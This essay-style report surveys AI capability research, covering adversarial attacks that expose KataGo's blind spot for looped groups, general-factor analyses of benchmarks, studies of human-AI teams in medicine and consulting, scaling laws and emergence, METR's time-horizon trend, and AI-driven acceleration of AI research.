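Researchers found the method by having a second program, the adversary, play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from whatever worked. The adversary learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of a group of stones that loops round and joins up with itself. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to prevent its capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned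 to do it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. The adversary was a poor player. Adam Gleave, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that the researchers could beat such adversaries "fairly easily".

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness:

- KataGo's developer added looped positions to its training. The new version defended well against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91 percent of games against an earlier version that was searching less.
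- The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The final version could beat every adversary it had trained against. A fresh one, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power, beat it 81 percent of the time at a moderate level of search.
- They built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. A looped attack beat that one too, in 78 percent of games.

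KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* why the fixes don't generalize. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, and loops rarely come up in those games. The number of different looped positions is enormous, since a loop can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and in a race with other groups or not. The program's knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't carry over to loops, and its knowledge of one loop carries over poorly to others. A person who has seen the trick once can usually handle all of them.

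KataGo stayed below amateur level in its weak spot while the rest of its play was superhuman, which matches none of the three outcomes above. The defences had some effect, since later attacks took more computing power to find and worked less well when KataGo searched more. The published tests end in 2024, and enthusiasts still collect positions that KataGo misreads so that it can train on them. But self-play seems to have a more general problem. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes research showing that the same kind of training fails on a category of games that includes Nim, in which two players take turns removing matchsticks.

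In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points, so KataGo had made up only about 7 of the 18. The conditions also favoured him because he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

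The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *Go Lives* that he thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was far better at judging who was ahead. In the chess teams of 2005, the machine calculated and the person judged. If Morse is right, those roles are now reversed in Go, and anyone who had planned for the old division would have given the person the wrong role.

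### One factor behind many benchmarks

Go programs do one thing. Language models do many, and their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. That suggests a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model by one number:

score = σ(α(C − D))

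Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and equals 50 percent when C and D are equal. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81 percent of the variation between models.

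Other researchers have calculated how much of the variation in scores a single dimension accounts for. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70 percent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026) reports the highest figure, 90 percent, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. For people taking mental tests, the usual figure is 40 to 60 percent.

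AI is probably less one-dimensional than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. When Krakauer analyzed periods separately, the share fell from 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. But the first group had eight models and the second only four, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

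A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on software problems and worse than predicted on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Epoch AI named this second dimension "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics.

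Comparing AI systems only with each other leaves out how they differ from people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank the tests' difficulty correctly for both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore rates people and models on four abilities. It placed the best models of August above every human group in scientific knowledge, but below human experts in abstract puzzles. It had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. Still, it shows how a strong general factor among AI systems can coexist with strengths and weaknesses very unlike ours.

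### Why scores rise together while gaps persist

A general factor shows that models which are better at one task are usually better at others. It says nothing about whether a given model is equally good at both. Suppose the formula fits perfectly, with α = 1, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3:

| Capability, C | Score when D = 1 | Score when D = 3 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
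| 0 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 6 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

Every score in the table follows from one number, and the second benchmark is always two units harder. The gap between the scores still widens and then almost vanishes. It shrinks only because neither score can pass 100 percent, and a harder version of the second test would bring it back. The leading models' scores of 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 may hide a difference in the same way. ARC Prize has twice replaced a test as models caught up with it, and models started far behind people on each new test.

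Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the models in that analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and developers' priorities can change.

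In the deep world, AI's weak spots should shrink even if nobody works on them, while in the contingent world they should last until someone works to close them. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual task that no model has trained on, to see whether scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. The Go program KataGo is one case where the training is public, and even direct work on its weakness protected it mainly against attacks it had already seen.

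## Do humans and AI do better together?

Even if AI's weak spots eventually disappear, people may be able to make up for them in the meantime. But different strengths don't guarantee a better team, because someone also has to know whose answer to trust on each question.

### Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time

Suppose two judges each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a third person decides whose answer to use. The decision matters only on questions that exactly one judge gets right. The table shows how the team's score depends on how much the judges' errors overlap and how often the third person picks the right judge on those questions.

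| The judges' errors | Questions only one judge gets right | Right pick half the time | Right pick three times in four | Right pick every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Independent | 32 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| Never shared | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

A team of a human and an AI gains nothing if both make identical errors (an error consistency of 1), even if it always picks the better answer, or if their errors differ but it picks between their answers by guessing. Once the errors are independent, making them more different adds at most four points, whereas learning which answer to trust adds 16.

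The chooser's job gets harder when one judge is much better than the other. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, with independent errors. A perfect chooser would be right 98 percent of the time. But in 100 questions, there are 38 that only the AI gets right and three that only the person gets right. To beat the AI alone, the chooser must pick correctly on more than 38 of those 41 questions, or about 93 percent. If the two judges were equally accurate, the chooser would need to pick correctly on only more than half of the questions that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong.

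*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites Fügener and colleagues, who name three conditions necessary for people and AI to collaborate successfully: they must have complementary skills, recognise those skills, and delegate well. Most research on whether AI is strong where humans are weak concerns only the first condition.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

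Combinations of people and AI did better than the stronger of the two alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), and worse when the AI was (g = −0.54). They also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved choosing between options, although the average gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

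A rough calculation, which assumes that human and AI errors were independent, supports this. When either the person or the AI had the right answer, but not both, the bird-watchers must have settled on it about 86 percent of the time, and they needed only 61 percent to match their own solo score. The review readers must have done so about 60 percent of the time, but they needed 69 percent to match the AI's solo score.

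More than 95 percent of the systems in this review left the final decision to a person, and most of the AI was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Newer evidence doesn't confirm that this was the start of an improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and analyse experiments with generative AI. The agents found 420 suitable papers by October. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

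The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models now well behind the best. Since stronger models widen the gap between humans and AI on many tasks, newer experiments could easily show worse results for teams.

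### Combining diagnoses by formula

A team can also work without anyone having to decide whom to trust. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written medical cases for which physicians had already submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

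The researchers then merged the lists with a formula that gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. They weighted each list's points by how accurate that model, or physicians as a group, had been on other cases. Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights, each puts a different disease first, and all three put Lyme disease second. Lyme disease gets 1.5 points and each first choice gets one, so the group's top diagnosis is one that nobody ranked first.

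Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. Models and physicians also tended to make different mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

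This method works because right answers agree, while wrong answers are spread across tens of thousands of possible diagnoses. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the advantage disappears. Zöller and colleagues warn that their cases came from a teaching platform that may leave out very common and very rare conditions, and that the gains are probably an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

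The models in that study are old, and the best one gained least from a physician's help. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which diagnosed 36 of 40 rare-disease cases correctly. A majority of senior physicians were right on 23 of the 40, and a majority of less experienced ones on 16. There were 13 cases that only the model got right, four that everyone missed, and none that only the physicians got right. Always choosing correctly between the model's answer and the physicians' majority answer would therefore have scored 36, the same as the model alone. Forty rare-disease cases are weak evidence about ordinary medicine.

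### Trials in which physicians had the last word

In most hospitals a physician would see the AI's suggestion and then decide, and three randomised trials have tested versions of this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the first, from 2024, in which 50 physicians had their usual resources and some also had a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then tried to make the AI a better partner. Their version of GPT-4 made its own assessment, pointed out where it differed from the physician's and criticised both. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases and showed about half of the clinicians fixed suggestions from GPT-5.

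| Trial | Clinicians without AI, percent | Clinicians with AI, percent | AI alone, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians (2024) | 74 | 76 | About 90 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 to 85 | 87 to 90 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37 | 58 | 77 |

The first two trials scored the quality of reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so scores can't be compared across rows. Within each row, the AI alone scored highest. The design that Everett and colleagues used left the smallest gap between clinicians with AI and the AI alone, and that gap was small enough to be due to chance. The design helped clinicians catch up with the AI, but there is no sign that the two together did better than the AI alone.

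Clinicians in one group gave the AI their own answers before it assessed the case. The researchers had told it to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the clinicians' answers had influenced it. This was a problem with the design, because an AI can't correct a clinician's mistake if it copies it.

### Trusting the AI too much

In some experiments, people follow the AI's suggestions and make errors they would not have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced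 ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, which might make less plausible mistakes, but the result shows that a trusted source can lead even experts to many wrong answers.

People and AI make some of the same mistakes independently, so it is easy to overstate how often AI's errors mislead people. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors and simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, the doctor never saw the AI's diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, 56 percent of the doctors' answers matched its error if they could see it, compared with 39 percent if they could not. The 17-point difference could be chance, and most of the matching errors would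 probably have happened anyway. Overall, the AI raised the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62 to 75 percent.

The best-known study outside medicine is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that the researchers chose one set of tasks within GPT-4's abilities and one task beyond them. On the set within its abilities, which involved developing and marketing a product, consultants with AI worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher.

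The other task was a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheet numbers were misleading unless read with a clue in the interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with AI and 60 percent for those with AI who had also been given a short introduction to writing prompts. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), consultants who questioned the AI's suggestions or used them selectively did better.

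A current model might well find the clue, so the experiment no longer shows which tasks are beyond AI. Because it compared consultants with and without AI, it measured how much AI helped or harmed them, not synergy. Consultants may still find it hard to tell which tasks AI can do.

### Trusting it too little

Relying too little on AI can be just as harmful as relying on it too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one measure, but seeing its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those results too little weight.

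In the kidney trial, clinicians started with a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 had the right one, and they corrected 85 of them (48 percent). Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong because of a bad suggestion. Similarly, each physician in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their initially wrong diagnoses.

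Telling the clinicians to trust AI more would have helped in the kidney trial but done harm in the mammogram study. They needed better information about when the AI was right, and neither group had much.

### Confidence is a poor guide

The obvious source of such information is the AI's own confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public. The researchers used the AI's answer when it was confident and the majority answer of several people otherwise. On 952 test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9 percent, people 49.9 percent, and the best combination 69.3 percent. The gain is about four questions, far too few to rule out luck.

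The possible gain was larger than that. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the items, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have added almost nine points to the AI's score. If their errors had been independent, the gain would have been about 15 points, so people and the AI often found the same items hard. But GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about whether someone was being deceptive, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

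Showing people the AI's two most likely answers didn't solve the problem, because it helped mainly when the AI was already right. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI's answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only five points, which could be chance.

A similarly titled paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), reports a larger unrealized gain from combining people and AI. On 717 items, people scored 46.1 percent and Anthropic's Sonnet 53.4 percent. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet and a person on each item would have scored 70.4 percent. The researchers tried twelve ways of combining people with Sonnet or Google's Gemini, and the best scored 53.4 percent, the same as Sonnet alone.

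### Teams that beat both members

Some recent human-AI teams have done better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with advice from both a conventional algorithm and a language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the model with the algorithm, scored 0.484. The gain was about 10 percent, but across only three test scenarios.

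The largest gains from combining humans and AI come from conversation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5 percent right alone. They then answered more questions while chatting with either GPT-4o, which scored 71 percent alone, or a small Llama model, which scored 39 percent. GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, and both pairings did better than the person or the model alone.

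People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice but could not reply to it. Those people improved only on items the AI got right, and did worse than people working alone on every item it got wrong. They achieved 21 to 38 percent of the improvement that someone who always chose correctly would have.

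A person and a model in conversation can reach an answer that neither would have reached alone, which is impossible when someone only chooses between their two finished answers. For example, the person might notice that the model has misread the question, and the model might then do a calculation that the person could not. But the model may correct itself when anyone asks it to look again, in which case some of the gain would come from extra attempts rather than from human knowledge.

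Some people were also much better at working with AI than others, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose messages showed more understanding of what the AI knew collaborated better with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Kasparov drew a similar lesson from the amateurs who won the 2005 team chess tournament. But both models in Riedl and Weidmann's study are from 2024, and neither was overwhelmingly better than the people using it.

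Dividing the work is another promising approach. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams whose members handled different parts of a task came closer to synergy, or went further beyond it, than other teams. But researchers didn't randomly assign the experiments to the two arrangements, so those teams may have had tasks that were easier to divide.

### What a worker earns when AI improves

Economists use "complement" in a different sense. Two inputs are complements if improving one makes the other more valuable, whether or not they make different errors. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when better AI would raise people's income and when it would lower it.

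In their model, each project is a problem with two parts, and solving it requires enough knowledge of both. AI knows more than people about one part and less about the other. A firm can have machines attempt projects and pass the ones they can't solve to a person, or have people attempt projects and consult a machine. People and machines can also work alone. There are more machines than people can work with, so human time is scarce, and competition between firms makes a person's wage equal to what that person adds to output.

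The result depends on what happens when one party asks the other for help. Ide and Talamàs consider two extremes, one where the parties can combine partial answers and one where a single party has to solve the whole problem.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the parts are calculation and judgement, with difficulties spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1. People can handle calculations up to 0.2 and judgements up to 0.8, while AI can handle calculations up to 0.9 and judgements up to 0.4. Giving help takes half as long as attempting a project. Alone, people complete 16 percent of projects (0.2 × 0.8) and AI completes 36 percent. If they can combine partial answers, they complete 72 percent together (0.9 × 0.8). If they can't, they complete only 44 percent. The model then gives these wages, where 1 is the value of a completed project:

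| AI's abilities | Wage if partial answers combine | Wage if only whole answers count |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation 0.9, judgement 0.4 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Calculation rises to 1 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| Judgement rises to 0.6 instead | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Perfect at both | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Perfect at calculation, no judgement | 1.60 | 0.32 |

In this model, improving AI where it is already strong never lowers the wage. When partial answers can be combined, machines that get better at calculation stop sending people projects that no person could have helped complete, and people can help complete some new ones. Improving AI's judgement lowers the wage, because machines stop passing on the questions that people could answer.

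When only complete answers count, better AI judgement can raise or lower the wage. It raises the wage if AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong area, as it is here. People then attempt the projects and consult a machine, and a more capable machine helps them complete more of the projects they would otherwise fail. One machine can advise several people, so each pays only part of its cost.

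Ide and Talamàs conclude that if partial answers can be combined, people with deep knowledge of one part of a problem would earn most alongside a deliberately jagged AI. If only whole answers count and people are weak enough in one area, they would earn most alongside an AI that is perfect at everything. Ide and Talamàs also point out that studies of human–AI teams usually don't distinguish between the two kinds of help, so they can't show which result to expect.

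The model isn't based on data, and real work probably falls between the extremes. It treats all people as identical, so it can't show who would gain and who would lose. It also assumes that firms can sell any amount of output at the same price, so each extra machine is worth as much as the last. If a glut of machines drove down the price of what they produce, people doing the same work would earn less too. This possibility also limits how much comparative advantage can protect them.

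In the model, the perfect AI is the clearest example of the difference between complementary workers and complementary errors. It makes no errors for people to correct, and a perfect chooser would always pick its answer. Yet where only whole answers count, people earn twice as much alongside it as they did at the start, because each project a person takes on saves most of the machine time that project would otherwise use. Conversely, a physician may catch a diagnostic model's mistakes, but a hospital has a financial reason to pay for that second opinion only if the mistakes cost more than the physician's time.

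## How well have AI abilities been forecast?

Anyone who plans around AI's present weaknesses needs to know how long they will last. Forecasters can argue that the combined effect of many ideas is predictable even if nobody knows who will have the next good one. Suppose 100 research projects are under way, each with an independent 10 percent chance of improving a model's score by one point. The total gain will be between 7 and 13 points about three-quarters of the time, even though nobody can say in advance which projects will succeed.

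This works only if there are many projects and their chances are independent. If a single project could add ten points, or if a new tool helped all 100 projects at once, the total would be much harder to predict.

### Scaling laws

The best-known trend in AI is the fall in a language model's loss, the average penalty it gets for the probabilities it gave to real text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as developers add computing power, training text or parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Some of these curves held while the quantity being added grew more than ten-million-fold. Design details, such as the number of layers, made little difference within a wide range.

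In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the size of the model and the amount of text into one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many word fragments it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the work, the group trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion adjustable numbers. They concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text. They then used this principle to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments.

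The group first published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though later fits differ. With these constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computing power and have a loss of 1.81. This means the larger model would typically give the fragment that actually comes next a probability of about 16 percent, compared with about 14 percent for Chinchilla.

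A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether a training run is worth its cost, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Suppose one text fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1 percent to giving them 99 percent. It now gets almost every sum right instead of almost none, yet its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. A precise forecast of an average can leave the particulars unknown, as it does for the chaotic logistic map, whose long-run averages are known exactly.

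### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describes an early project that scored a large collection of tasks on how steadily performance rose with model size and on how abruptly it improved.

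In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the chance of getting each one right is the same, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right:

| Accuracy on each step | Answers with all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so would a much worse model. If only final answers were marked, there would be no visible progress for several generations of models and then a leap. Someone who marked each step would have seen steady improvement all along and could have used the table to forecast the leap.

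That is a good reply to the claim that the leap was unforeseeable, but an employer who needs a correct answer would still find the model useless one year and useful the next. It also requires someone to know the steps in advance and have a way to grade them.

Scoring methods do not explain every sudden gain in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, ability appeared only once the loss fell below a certain threshold, even when scoring gave partial credit. A forecaster could combine a known threshold with a scaling law to predict when the ability would arrive, but could not find the threshold from the results of models still above it. Chance can add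 to the suddenness, since the random seed used to train a small model sometimes determines whether it learns a skill at all.

### Predicting one skill from scale

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to test how often scaling laws extend to individual tasks. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases, and small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Larger models do worse on some tasks, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists, along with emergence, among the complications to smooth scaling.

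*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing measures carefully reduces these irregularities but does not remove them. It also cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability if the training data stay the same, even when the size and design of the model change. This condition seriously limits the finding's use outside the laboratory, because companies change their data from one model to the next and keep most of the details secret.

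*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecasting method that replaces the formula with a neural network, trained on the training histories of openly available models to predict how scores develop. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were wrong by an average of two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. Some of this success comes from giving the network the earlier scores of the model being forecast on the same task, so it has no basis for forecasting a skill that nobody has tested.

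Pretraining loss is also a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2020, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can greatly improve a model's mathematics without much changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, avoids this difficulty by measuring finished systems. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. Forecasters could extend this trend without knowing what researchers would invent.

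Horizons grew faster than the trend line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. With a doubling every seven months, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of just over three hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR had already noticed the change in January, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, or 89 days for those since 2024. Continuing the 89-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given about 15 hours for February 2026, much closer to the result. But that trend became visible only after most of the growth had happened. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's original set.

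The scale itself may account for part of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through much of the easier range in 2024. This doesn't explain the growth from one hour to 12 hours, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes.

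In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that applies equally to all models shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR's data therefore give better support to a forecast that horizons will double in a few months than to a forecast that a model will complete tasks that take people 12 hours.

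People who followed this evidence closely still guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered that prediction much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Others expected growth to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, plots a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of the year.

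Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning. An hour-long task, such as finding one bug, is hard to split up, while a software project of several months is usually a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents can do each job and keep good notes, the step from two-week tasks to year-long ones could be small. But dividing up a large project well may take months of skilled work.

### When AI helps to build AI

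Forecasts based on the trends above are reliable only if whatever drives progress stays roughly the same. In the example of the 100 research projects, a tool that helped all of them at once would make the forecast wrong, and AI may now be such a tool.

Between August and October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A forecaster who had extended that earlier trend would therefore have expected about half the progress that followed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

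The figure is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rivals. Outsiders therefore can't check the strongest part of the case.

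Few specialists had forecast a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. That was the useful evidence in this case, since the past trend barely showed the effect.

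We also can't infer much about which abilities will improve from a doubling in overall pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's public tests two weeks later, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who correctly forecast the growth in coding ability would have been wrong to assume that judgement was growing with it.

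### A jump in one skill and not its neighbour

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Hacking involves at least two skills. The first is finding a flaw, such as a program's failure to check how long an input is. The second is exploiting the flaw by constructing an input that makes the program do something it shouldn't, such as run an intruder's commands.

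Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

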